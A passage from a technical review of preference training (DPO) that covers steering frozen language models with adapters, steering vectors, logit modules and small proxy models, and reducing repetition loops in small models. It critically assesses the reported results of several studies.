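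ADPA takes more computation than daDPO because it requires training the teacher with DPO, then running both the original and the DPO-trained teacher on every student answer. Gao and colleagues used eight data-centre GPUs for the teachers and four consumer GPUs for students under 2 billion parameters. With the scores already stored, training the student took about as much computation as ordinary distillation. ADPA also requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary because it scores individual tokens.

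### Is size the cause of weak gains?

The best evidence for an effect of size comes from Zhang and colleagues. After the same supervised stage with the same prompts and teacher, DPO added 0.61 points on MT-Bench for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.01 for the 0.5-billion one. The pairs still differed, because each model supplied its own rejected answers. Zhang and colleagues also deleted weights from Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model. DPO added 0.10 points after they deleted 20% of the weights and 0.24 after they deleted half, whereas a simple capacity limit would have made the gain smaller as more weights were deleted.

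Danube3-500M is another reason for doubt. With the same prompts, it gained nothing from DPO but 0.21 points from ADPA+, so the model was capable of a better policy than the one it learned from preference pairs alone. Size may still matter, since a model might need ADPA+'s more detailed signal because it is small.

Scarce data is an equally good explanation in some cases. Feng and Yang conclude that preference training works only when both the model and the dataset are large enough, but they trained a single model size, and their sonnet experiments used at most 325 pairs. Danube2-1.8B gained 0.07 points from about 7,000 pairs, while the slightly smaller Qwen model gained 0.61 points from nearly 50,000. The two runs also differed in model, pair source and tuning, so the difference in gains can't be attributed to the amount of data alone.

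The evidence that poor pairs are the cause is stronger, because Pan and colleagues changed the answers while holding the model and prompts constant. Improving only the chosen answers raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Their model had 8 billion parameters, and none of these studies repeated the experiment on a model below 1 billion. Separating the causes at that scale would require training several sizes of one model family on the same prompts, with pairs of controlled quality, β tuned for each size, and several runs per setting.

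## Can preference training steer a model whose weights stay frozen?

In preference training, "frozen" can describe either the reference model or the base model. Ordinary DPO uses a frozen *reference* only for comparison, while the trainer updates the model itself. With a frozen *base*, the model's own weights never change because the trainer adds a small part and updates only that part.

*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) describes using DPO to train one small adapter per human value, with the frozen original model as the reference. Switching the adapter off gives the reference probabilities, so training doesn't need a second copy of the weights.

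Because the base weights stay frozen, removing the added part restores the original model. While the part is active, though, the model can behave differently, and in some experiments a frozen model lost most of its ability in arithmetic or general knowledge.

### Where the trained part can sit

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put several methods into one formula. A linear layer turns an input vector $h$ into $Wh + b$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ a fixed vector. Steering changes one or both:

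$$h' = (W + m\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m\,\Delta b)$$

$m$ sets the strength. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) makes $\Delta W$ the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, so it adds $BAh$, which varies with the input. A *steering vector* changes only $b$, so it adds the same vector for every input. In a layer 1,536 numbers wide, a steering vector has 1,536 trainable parameters, while LoRA at rank 8 has 24,576.

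| Trained part | What it adds | Does the addition depend on the text so far? |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | $BAh$, to the output of a weight matrix | Yes |
| Steering vector | One vector, to the hidden state at some layer | No |
| Sparse-feature adapter | A few feature directions, in amounts computed from the hidden state | Yes |
| Attention adapters | $BAh$, to four projections inside attention | Yes |
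| Logit bias | One fixed number per token, to the logits | No |
| Logit module | Numbers computed from the last hidden state, to the logits | Yes |

Xu and colleagues varied the strength $m$ on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. As $m$ rose, the target concept became more likely, at first in proportion to $m$ and then more slowly. The models' ability to produce coherent, relevant text peaked near $m = 0$ and fell in both directions. Weight updates, LoRA and steering vectors all showed this trade-off.

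### What a fixed vector can and cannot do

The limits of a fixed vector follow from the softmax. If $h$ is the final hidden state and $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the vectors of two candidate next tokens, the gap between their log-probabilities is the gap between their logits:

$$\log \pi(a \mid x) - \log \pi(b \mid x) = h \cdot e_a - h \cdot e_b = h \cdot (e_a - e_b)$$

The log-probability gap is therefore linear in $h$. Adding a vector $v$ to the final hidden state changes the gap by $v \cdot (e_a - e_b)$, which is the same in every context because it does not depend on $h$.

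Suppose a model gives Blur a logit of 3 and Oasis 2 for the question about the Boardwalk, where Oasis is correct. For a question about who released the album *Parklife*, it gives Blur 2.5 and Oasis 2, and Blur is correct. A vector added to the final hidden state raises Oasis relative to Blur by the same amount on both questions. Fixing the first answer requires a shift of more than 1, but any shift above 0.5 makes the second answer wrong, so no such vector can make both answers right.

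*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) similarly finds that, in a simplified model, steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on the token and the steering strength. In a real network, a vector added at an earlier layer passes through further nonlinear layers, so its effect can vary with the text, even though the vector itself doesn't depend on the user's question.

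In the earlier example with "Yes", "No" and "Never", DPO pushed the hidden state along this difference, $e_a - e_b$. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer* that the difference varies between training pairs with different tokens, so a single direction for all pairs is only an approximation. For longer answers, the identity is exact only where the two answers first differ.

The simplest case is a logit bias, a fixed number added to each token's logit. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) starts from the target that DPO shares with RLHF, the reference distribution multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. Sampling from this target one token at a time requires adding to each token's logit the logarithm of the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the base model's possible continuations after that token. This correction depends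 on the prompt and the text so far, so a fixed bias is exact only if the differences between tokens' corrections are the same in every context.

They also bound the cost of falling short. If the fixed bias misses the ideal correction by at most $\varepsilon$ at every step, measured over the whole vocabulary, the average reward changes by at least

$$\frac{V_0}{R}\left(1 - e^{-R/\beta}\right) - R\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{T/8}$$

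Here $R$ is the range of the reward, $T$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $V_0$ is the average variance of the reward among the base model's answers to a prompt. For a reward of 1 or 0, $V_0$ is at most 0.25, so the bound guarantees an improvement on 100-token answers only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.07, and on 2,048-token answers only if it is below 0.016. Real corrections are unlikely to be that uniform, but a bias can still help where the guarantee does not hold. Cohen and colleagues trained a bias on right and wrong answers, without preference pairs, and it improved the maths and reasoning scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They expect such a bias to suit formatting and stopping cues, which are similar in many contexts.

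### Vectors trained on preferences

Early steering vectors involved no preference loss. Researchers ran pairs of contrasting texts through the model and averaged the differences between the hidden states, a method called contrastive activation addition (CAA). *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that such vectors often represent the wanted behaviour inaccurately, and replaces the averaging with *bi-directional preference optimisation* (BiPO):

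$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(d\,\beta \log \frac{\pi_{dv}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - d\,\beta \log \frac{\pi_{dv}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

The policy $\pi_{dv}$ is the frozen model with $d$ times the vector $v$ added at one layer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model without it. The trainer draws $d$ at random as +1 or −1. The loss is the ordinary DPO loss when $d$ is +1. When $d$ is −1, the trainer subtracts the vector and swaps the roles of the preferred and rejected answers, so subtracting the finished vector should produce the opposite behaviour.

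*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports 32 BiPO vectors that made Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user. Vectors at middle layers worked best.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspect that BiPO's reference term restrains unusual behaviour. The DPO loss supports this suspicion. Suppose the frozen model finds the wanted answer $e^{50}$ times less likely than the ordinary one, and β is 0.1. Once training has made the two equally likely, the implicit reward gap is 5 and the gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.007, so further updates do little to favour the wanted answer. A loss without a reference would still have a weight of 0.5 at that point.

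*Reference-free preference steering* (RePS) drops the reference term and gives extra weight to preferred answers to which the unsteered model assigns low probability. For negative steering, it removes the part of the hidden state that points along the steering vector. The researchers trained steering vectors, LoRA and a third low-rank method on Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, with 72 pairs per concept. RePS beat both BiPO and supervised training at every size, but writing the concept into the prompt still worked better. Dropping the reference term also removes the reference distribution that the original model supplied, so RePS is better suited to making a concept appear reliably than to producing exact probabilities.

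### Additions that depend on the text

A trained adapter can avoid the limits of a fixed vector by reading the hidden state before changing it. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, did this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as flattery or list formatting. Their adapter reads the hidden state at one layer and selects which features to strengthen or weaken. They trained it on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a preference loss without a reference policy, and found that static vectors could not reduce this loss adequately. *YaPO* (2026) trains a vector in the same kind of feature space.

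The adapter learned the preferences but severely damaged the models' arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 53% to 7%, and the 9-billion-parameter model fell from 76% to 0%. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that the dictionary's features mix preferences with mathematical ability. The lack of a reference model does not fully explain the drop, because full fine-tuning with the same loss left the 9-billion-parameter model at 78%. The smaller model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, rose from 30% to 42%. That rise probably has little to do with knowledge, because Jafari and colleagues used a different scoring method and measured 57% for the same model before preference training.

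The features also show what the adapter learned from the preference data. Steering lowered the smaller model's loss from 6.99 to 2.58. Cancelling the adapter's changes to style features, such as lists and punctuation, raised the loss to 5.12, so style accounted for more than half of the improvement. Cancelling its changes to features for honesty, safety and ethics raised the loss only to 2.63.

MetaSteer puts LoRA matrices on four projections inside every attention layer. Attention compares a *query* vector from the current token with a *key* vector from each earlier token, and the resulting scores determine how much of each earlier token's *value* vector passes into the *output*. Jafari and colleagues show that adapting queries and keys changes the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ by

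$$\delta_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\, z_i\, M\, z_j^{\top}$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the tokens' hidden states, $d$ is their width, and $M$ is a matrix that stays the same after training. The change depends on both tokens, so one set of trained numbers can have different effects in different contexts.

MetaSteer trains each model once, using the standard DPO loss with a frozen reference on pairs for many concepts, and then tests it on new concepts. AxBench scores from 0 to 2 how well an answer combines a concept with the user's instruction and fluent text. On this benchmark, all six models beat the best prompting method, by margins ranging from 0.06 points for Qwen3-4B to 0.65 for Llama-3.2-3B. Five of the six followed the instruction slightly less well than with prompting. The prompt also names the concept during MetaSteer's training and use, so the results compare prompting alone with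 prompting plus training.

Jafari and colleagues compared these effects with those of CAA vectors for 150 concepts. The effects matched most closely for broad changes, such as a switch of language or output format, and less closely for how an answer develops an argument. A simple vector may therefore be enough to change format, even though it cannot distinguish between individual facts.

This method preserved general abilities better than the sparse-feature adapter did. In seven models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, MMLU accuracy never changed by more than 0.9 points. But Jafari and colleagues did not test arithmetic, and they found that steering could weaken refusals of harmful requests.

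### A logit module on a frozen Gemma

Kishore (2026), in *Safe Error Correction for Language Models*, tested a module at the very end of the network. The base is Gemma 4 E2B, a Google model with 4.65 billion parameters for text. The module reads its final hidden state $h$ and corrects its logits:

$$\hat{\ell} = \ell_{\text{base}} + g\, W_{\text{up}}\, \text{GELU}(W_{\text{down}}\, h)$$

$W_{\text{down}}$ compresses the 1,536 numbers in $h$ to 128. GELU is a smooth function that lets large positive values through and suppresses negative ones. $W_{\text{up}}$ then produces a correction for each of the 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary. The gate $g$ is a single trainable number that starts near zero, so the module begins with almost no effect. The module has 34 million trainable parameters, nearly all of them in $W_{\text{up}}$.

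The training file has 83,400 pairs for 17,810 different prompts about facts, arithmetic and everyday situations. In each pair, the chosen answer is correct and the rejected one is a wrong answer from the frozen base. Kishore began with 2,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers and paraphrased prompts, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_{\text{corrected}}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

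$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual supervised loss with extra weight on certain answer tokens and on the marker that ends the answer. The KL term penalises departures from the base, but only at the tokens of the training answers. After this came 500 steps of preference training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x)]\big), \qquad \beta = 0.1$$

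Here $y_c$ is the correct answer and $y_r$ is the base model's wrong answer. Unlike standard DPO, this loss has no reference policy, so it does not measure change from any starting distribution. A reference would have added little computation, because the module already needs the base model's logits at every step. The KL term belongs to the supervised stage, so the only explicit restraints on the preference stage are its short length and low learning rate.

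The whole process took about 25 minutes on an Apple M4 computer. Generating text was slow, at about a second per token, because the software reran the network on the full text for every new token. The formula uses only the newest hidden state, so ordinary caching should remove most of that delay.

For comparison, Kishore trained LoRA matrices with 6.6 million parameters on the same data. The main test was a 60-question exam split equally among arithmetic, facts and practical situations. In one question, a room feels stuffy, and the expected answer is "open a window". An answer counts as correct if it contains the expected words.

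| | Exam | Reworded exam | MMLU | BoolQ | Car-wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen base | 7/60 (11.7%) | not measured | 125/200 (62.5%) | 144/200 (72.0%) | 6/8 |
| With logit module | 32/60 (53.3%) | 52/120 (43.3%) | 125/200 (62.5%) | 144/200 (72.0%) | 6/8 |
| With LoRA | 50/60 (83.3%) | 93/120 (77.5%) | 64/200 (32.0%) | 110/200 (55.0%) | 0/8 |

BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and car-wash has only eight questions. The module's total score is 53.3%, which Kishore wrongly describes as the share of the base model's errors that the module corrects. The base model made 53 errors. The module's net gain of 25 correct answers equals 47% of that number, and LoRA's net gain of 43 equals 81%.

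The exam is weak evidence of performance on new questions, because all 60 prompts appear word for word in the training data. The reworded version mostly adds phrases such as "Can you answer:" to the same prompts. Memorisation can produce a perfect score on its own. According to the model card for eulogik's *Prajna-V2*, an earlier module by Kishore's group, the system scored 60 out of 60 with a lookup table of stored answers and 24 without it.

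#### Why did MMLU survive?

The logit module matched the base's score exactly on all three other tests. This may simply be because the module hardly changes the output on text unlike its training data. Kishore attributes the result partly to the frozen base, which has "nothing to forget". But LoRA also left the base frozen, as Kishore acknowledges, so freezing cannot explain the difference between the module and LoRA. The KL term is also a doubtful explanation, because MMLU stayed at 62.5% in a run with a tenth of the KL weight.

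LoRA's collapse may have had more to do with the training recipe than with LoRA itself. Kishore trained it for 3,000 supervised steps instead of 2,000 and 600 preference steps instead of 500, and the losses he lists for it include no KL term. MetaSteer's adapters are also LoRA matrices, and they changed MMLU scores by less than a point. Scoring could also have contributed to the drop. On HellaSwag, the base model and the logit module both scored 0 out of 200 because the scoring program looked for a single letter and the models wrote sentences. If LoRA learned to give short free-text answers like those in the training data, it could have lost marks on MMLU for the same reason.

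#### What did DPO contribute?

Kishore reports no version of the logit module with supervised training alone, so DPO's share of the module's gain can't be isolated. The training settings suggest that the share was small. AdamW, the optimiser he used, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. On this rough estimate, the preference stage could move a weight less than a hundredth as far as the supervised stage could.

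The test of the KL term has a similar flaw. When Kishore cut λ from 0.1 to 0.01, exam accuracy fell from 32 to 21 out of 60, and he calls the term critical in his abstract. But he also doubled the module's inner width from 128 to 256 and raised the number of DPO steps from 500 to 2,000, so the cause is uncertain, as he acknowledges in the paper. Another run with 2,000 DPO steps, the original λ and width, and more supervised training again scored 32. This makes the extra DPO steps a less likely cause, but it was a single run and he no longer has its logs.

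The only direct comparison with and without DPO used a different module, which has 1.6 million parameters and changes the hidden state at layer 7 of 35. After supervised training, it scored 30 out of 60 on the exam questions and 67 out of 120 on the reworded ones. After DPO was added, it scored 30 and 66. On small samples, MMLU accuracy went from 4 of 6 questions to 4 of 30 (13%), below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and the model gave the same answer to every BoolQ question.

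Kishore argues that preference training at layer 7 disrupts everything downstream because the change passes through 27 more layers. That is plausible, but the preference loss also lacked a reference that might have limited the damage. He ran the experiment once, without trying other settings, and didn't keep the checkpoint or logs for the DPO version.

The card for eulogik's released logit module, *Prajna-CRNv2*, gives about 53% as the ceiling for frozen-base methods. The group's own results contradict this, since LoRA reached 83% and the lookup table 100% on the same frozen base. Kishore's paper more carefully describes 53% as the best result among the configurations he tried.

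### Steering with a small tuned model

A trainer can also leave the frozen model without any added part and train a smaller model instead. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, start from the fact that any tuned model equals its reference multiplied by the ratio of the two. They take the ratio from a small pair of models and apply it to a large frozen one, a method they call *emulated fine-tuning*:

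$$\pi(y_t) \propto \pi_{\text{large}}(y_t)\; \frac{\pi_{\text{small, tuned}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{small, ref}}(y_t)}$$

All these probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the text so far. If DPO trained the small model, the logarithm of the ratio is the model's implicit reward divided by β. In the example with answers A, B and C, suppose training moved a small model's probabilities from the reference exactly to the target, and the large model starts from different probabilities.

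| Answer | Small reference | Small tuned | Ratio | Large frozen | Large steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 0.33 | 50% | 13.9% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 2.33 | 40% | 77.8% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 10% | 8.3% |

The large model receives the small model's change, so it misses the small model's target by an amount that depends on its own starting distribution. The user can adjust the strength of the change by raising the ratio to a power α, which for one-token answers has the same effect as dividing β by α. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes a related method, decoding-time realignment, which approximates DPO-trained models at other values of β without retraining.

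For longer answers, the method is only approximate, even if the small model is a perfect DPO optimum. In the analysis by Cohen and colleagues, the exact correction for a token averages over the large model's possible continuations after that token. The small pair's ratio reflects the small model's continuations instead.

Mitchell and colleagues tested the idea on Llama and Falcon models, with GPT-4 as the judge. Steering a large base model with a small chat model closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between a small chat model and a large one. Combining a small base model with the ratio from a large chat model mainly improved helpfulness.

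*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula in terms of logits, adding the tuned small model's logits to the large model's and subtracting the untuned small model's. Steering the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with the tuned and untuned 7-billion-parameter models closed an average of 88% of the gap to the chat version that Meta had trained directly, but the gains varied widely by task. The win rate on open-ended instructions rose from 3.7% to 88.0%, close to the chat version's 90.4%. The arithmetic score rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, only about half of the way to the chat version's 51.8%.

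The same paper gives good evidence that a small tuned model can steer larger frozen models to use a particular format. Liu and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic solutions that end with four hash signs and the answer. The larger models steered by it used this ending more than 99.7% of the time. On programming tasks, however, the steered models usually did no better than the small programming model alone.

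This kind of steering runs two additional small models at every decoding step. If they have 7 billion parameters each and the large model has 70 billion, this adds about 20% to the computation. The small models must be a matched pair so that the errors they share cancel in the ratio. In *Proxy Policy Steering* (2026), which applies the idea to robots, subtracting the large base model's output instead of the small reference model's cut the success rate from 64% to 55%.

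The models normally also need a shared vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes that requirement by combining predictions for bytes instead of tokens. In *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025), the small tuned model writes the opening of the answer and the large frozen model continues it.

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, used DPO to improve a small model that guides a larger, frozen one. The frozen model was Qwen2.5-32B, and the guide was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length. They sampled solutions to maths problems from both models and built 10,000 pairs in which one model was right and the other wrong. Some pairs trained the guide to keep the large model's correct answers, and others trained it to correct the large model's mistakes.

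| Model | Maths, average of four tests | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide alone | 33.4% | 28.9% | 36.2% |
| Frozen 32B model | 31.2% | 36.9% | 48.3% |
| Frozen model with original guide | 39.8% | 41.8% | 54.1% |
| Frozen model with DPO-trained guide | 41.5% | 42.4% | 52.4% |
| 32B model trained directly to reason | 57.6% | 55.6% | 75.4% |

This experiment separates DPO's contribution from the rest, which Kishore's experiment with the logit module did not. Most of the gain came from the original guide. DPO added 1.7 points in maths and 0.6 in science, while the code score fell by 1.7. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to training pairs that covered only maths, but on 200 programming problems it could also be chance.

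## Can it stop a small model from repeating itself?

Repetition loops suit preference training better than most errors do. A short program can detect a loop, so labelling takes little work, and the model can usually write a sensible continuation, since many loops disappear at a higher temperature. In three projects that used looping answers as the rejected ones, DPO made loops rarer in every model. It rarely removed them completely, and some of the results come from only a few outputs.

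### How a loop starts and feeds itself

A loop begins when the most probable next token reopens a passage the model has already written. Liquid AI's July 2026 post *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* counts the tokens that opened about 20,000 loops in an early version of the company's LFM2.5-2.6B model. "The" opened 11.4% of them, "So" 4.5%, "Alternatively" 3.2% and "Wait" 2.6%. These words are harmless in most places, and "Wait" often introduces a useful check. But training has made them probable almost everywhere, so they rank first when the model has no strong candidate for the next token. This fits Pipis and colleagues' finding that OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its greedy responses to harder contest problems and 13% of its responses to easier ones.

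Pipis and colleagues found a second cause of repetition, besides steps that are hard to learn. In another version of their path-finding task, five routes from a junction were equally good. The network learned probabilities close to 20% for each, but it tended to give the same routes slightly higher probabilities whenever it returned to the junction. On 80% of successive visits, the most probable route was the same as before. Under greedy decoding, this slight bias sent the network down the same wrong route repeatedly, and it reached the goal in only 44% of trials, compared with about 99% under sampling.

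Pipis and colleagues also added one looping example per thousand to the training data of the first version, which reproduced the way loops reinforce themselves. This was too little to change the network's behaviour early in an answer, but once a loop had begun, the probability of continuing it rose towards 1.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, separate the chance of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it:

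$$P(\text{output is mostly repetition}) \le R\,\rho^{\,\ell}$$

$R$ is the chance of entering a loop, $\rho$ is the highest chance of staying in it at any one step, and $\ell$ is the number of consecutive steps it must last to dominate the output. Halving $R$ halves the bound. If $\ell$ is 100, lowering $\rho$ from 0.99 to 0.97 cuts the bound by a factor of almost eight.

A low temperature raises $\rho$. Suppose a loop repeats a ten-token sentence, and at each token the model has one alternative that would break the loop. The table gives the chance of ten more repetitions.

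| Probability of each loop token at T = 1 | Ten more repetitions at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 29% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 76% |
| 99% | 37% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99.99% |

Greedy decoding would continue the loop every time in all four rows. The last row also shows why raising the temperature late helps little. Top-p sampling can make it impossible to leave the loop even earlier, because with a threshold of 0.95, a loop token that reaches 95% probability is the only token left to sample.

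Lee and colleagues also tested how much a loop depends on its opening tokens. They generated 1,000 passages with a Llama model, found where each loop began, replaced the first two tokens there with other highly probable ones, and let the model continue. Under greedy decoding, the share of looping passages fell from 26.6% to 10.8%. Under sampling, it fell from 5.9% to 0.7%, but this drop is harder to interpret because a fresh sample from the same point would have avoided some of the loops anyway.

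### Looping answers as the rejected ones

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, a January 2026 post about a 1.2-billion-parameter reasoning model, gives the share of looping outputs after each training stage.

| Stage just completed | Outputs that loop |
|---|---|
| Midtraining (a late phase of pretraining, here with reasoning traces) | 15.74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.98% |
| DPO | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

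To build the pairs, Liquid AI drew six answers to each prompt from the fine-tuned model, five by sampling and one by greedy decoding, and had a judge model score them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one. If any of the six looped, a looping answer became the rejected one, whatever its score. Otherwise, the lowest-scoring answer was rejected, and the pair trained the model for general quality. All the pairs were on-policy, so the model was trained to avoid loops it had produced itself.

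In Liquid AI's tests, DPO removed 71% of the loops that remained after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then removed 92% of the rest, helped by a penalty on repeated word sequences early in that stage. The often-quoted fall from 15.74% to 0.36% therefore combines the effects of both stages. Liquid AI describes the test prompts only as representative and doesn't report how many it used or the decoding settings.

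#### Transcribing scanned pages

Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, trained five models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to transcribe documents, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese, into JSON. After supervised fine-tuning, four strong models transcribed 23,726 pages, and a much larger model scored their transcriptions along with each page's reference transcription. The five transcriptions of each page gave ten possible pairs, and the team kept about a fifth of these, or 49,170. They deliberately kept looping transcriptions as rejected answers. All five models appear to have trained on the same pairs, so most of the answers each model saw were not its own.

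The test had 496 pages. An output counted as a loop if it reached the length limit and contained repeated spans. The transcription score averages two measures of similarity to the correct text, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Loops, untuned | After SFT | After DPO | Score after SFT | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% (5 pages) | 0.40% or 0.60% (2 or 3) | 0.928 | 0.927 |
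| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% (8 pages) | 0.20% (1) | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% | 1.61% (8 pages) | 1.01% (5) | 0.904 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 3.23% (16 pages) | 1.41% (7) | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.96% | 16.13% (80 pages) | 4.03% (20) | 0.640 | 0.654 |

olmOCR has two figures after DPO because two tables in the paper disagree.

The 87.6% reduction that Cardoso and colleagues highlight for Nanonets is a drop from about eight looping pages to one. Chance alone would rarely produce it, but one more looping page would have brought the reduction down to 75%. For each of the two 7-billion-parameter models, the change is two or three pages, which is weak evidence on its own. The combined evidence is stronger, because loops became rarer in all five models. Gemma's drop from 80 looping pages to 20 is far too large for chance, and the other four models went from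 37 in total to 15 or 16.

The results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B are less favourable to DPO. Before tuning, the model transcribed badly but looped on only three pages. Supervised fine-tuning raised its transcription score from 0.549 to 0.819 but also raised the number of looping pages to 16. DPO reduced that number to seven, still more than before tuning, and made the transcriptions somewhat worse. Cardoso and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that DPO preserved or improved quality.

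The paper is also inconsistent about how the DPO settings were chosen. According to one passage, benchmark performance was considered; according to another, the benchmark played no part in choosing models. If it was used, the reported results are somewhat too favourable.

Loops slow processing as well as reducing quality, because a looping page runs to the limit of 8,192 tokens and occupies memory that other requests need. In one scenario, replacing looping requests with ordinary ones would cut total processing time by 42%. On the benchmark, where loops were mostly rare, DPO made less difference to speed. Gemma's average time per page fell from 1.43 to 1.21 seconds, but both 7-billion-parameter models became slightly slower.

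#### Explaining banking software

Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, encountered repetition loops in a system that explains the code behind bank transactions. Most runs contained a loop, and a job that normally took 28 minutes took between 40 and 160 minutes when the model looped. In their preference pairs, the chosen answer was the correct output and the rejected answer repeated a line 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. They wrote the rejected answers by hand or by script instead of sampling them.

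| Output | Loops before DPO | Loops after DPO | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business rules | 13% to 30% | 0% | 30 |
| Lists of method calls | 60% | 2% | 25 |
| Flowchart code | 45% | 0% | 28 |

These are the most dramatic results for DPO, and the least reliable. One loop in 25 cases would be 4%, so a rate of 2% can't come from a single pass through the test. Wang and colleagues also report p-values below 0.001 for all three kinds of output. For business rules, the model looped in 4 of 30 cases in one run before training, 9 of 30 in another, and none of 30 after training. An exact two-sided test comparing each earlier run with the result after training gives p-values of about 0.11 and 0.002, both above 0.001.

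The model may also have learned from the pairs to write shorter answers, which would give it fewer chances to loop. In the published example for business rules, the rejected answer goes into far more detail than the chosen one. Wang and colleagues report no measure of output quality after DPO.

The experiments also varied the amount of repetition in the rejected answers. Loop rates were 5% to 8% after training with two repetitions per rejected answer, and 0% to 2% with eight or sixteen. Each test had 25 to 30 cases, so that difference is one or two loops.

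### How much of the drop comes from DPO?

None of the three projects compared DPO with further supervised training on the same chosen answers. That comparison matters because Pan and colleagues got nearly all of DPO's gain in chat quality from imitating the best answers. Imitation seems less effective against loops. Supervised fine-tuning barely changed the loop rate of Liquid AI's model and made loops more common in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. But the supervised and DPO stages used different data, so these results don't show which method reduces loops more when both use the same answers.

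Lee and colleagues come closer. They removed a quarter of the width of Llama-3.1-8B, a way of compressing a model that makes loops more common, and then fine-tuned the result. For preference training, they let the compressed model write passages and cut each looping passage just before the loop began. The compressed model's own continuation became the rejected answer, and a continuation by the original model became the chosen one. They compared DPO with their own method, RePAIR, whose loss is

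$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(0,\; m + \ell^{+} - \ell^{-}\right)$$

Here $\ell^{+}$ and $\ell^{-}$ are the average losses per token on the good and the looping continuation. The objective is zero once $\ell^{+}$ is lower than $\ell^{-}$ by at least the margin $m$. Unlike DPO, it has no reference policy.

| Training | Repeated 3-token spans | Repeated 6-token spans | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.88% | 6.56% | 23.05 |
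| DPO | 9.76% | 3.45% | 23.29 |
| RePAIR | 8.28% | 3.01% | 23.72 |
| Human-written text | 2.62% | 0.24% | – |

DPO nearly halved the share of repeated six-token spans. RePAIR reduced it a little more but raised perplexity more, and both methods still left far more repetition than human text contains. Some of the benefit may still come from imitating the original model, which wrote the chosen continuations.

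DPO greatly reduces looping but does not eliminate it. In models from Liquid AI and from Cardoso and colleagues, it removed roughly 40% to 90% of the loops that remained after supervised fine-tuning. Some loops remained after DPO alone in every test with more than 30 cases. Badly built preference pairs can even cause endless output if they make the end-of-answer marker less probable.

### Training only the token that opens the loop

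DPO compares whole answers, which is inefficient when the fault lies at one point. A looping answer may contain hundreds of sensible tokens before the loop, and DPO pushes their probability down along with the rest. The push is weak deep inside the loop, where each token's probability is close to one, because its effect on a token's own logit is proportional to one minus that probability. A token at 50% receives 500 times the push of a token at 99.9%.

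*Final token preference optimisation* (FTPO) trains on a single token position instead. The method comes from *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2026), a study of overused words and phrases. Liquid AI adapted it to repetition loops and called the result Antidoom.

To provoke repetition, Antidoom generates answers to difficult prompts at a low temperature. It then searches them for any section that repeats at least four times and covers at least 60 characters. The first token of the first repeat becomes the rejected token, and everything before it becomes the prompt.

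The chosen tokens are the model's own next-best candidates at that position. The program filters out very short tokens and stray symbols, then keeps up to 20 of the rest. With only one chosen token, training might replace one overused word with another. The developers also limit how often each token can appear in the data. Otherwise "Wait" and a few other tokens would dominate it, and suppressing them too strongly makes the model reason worse.

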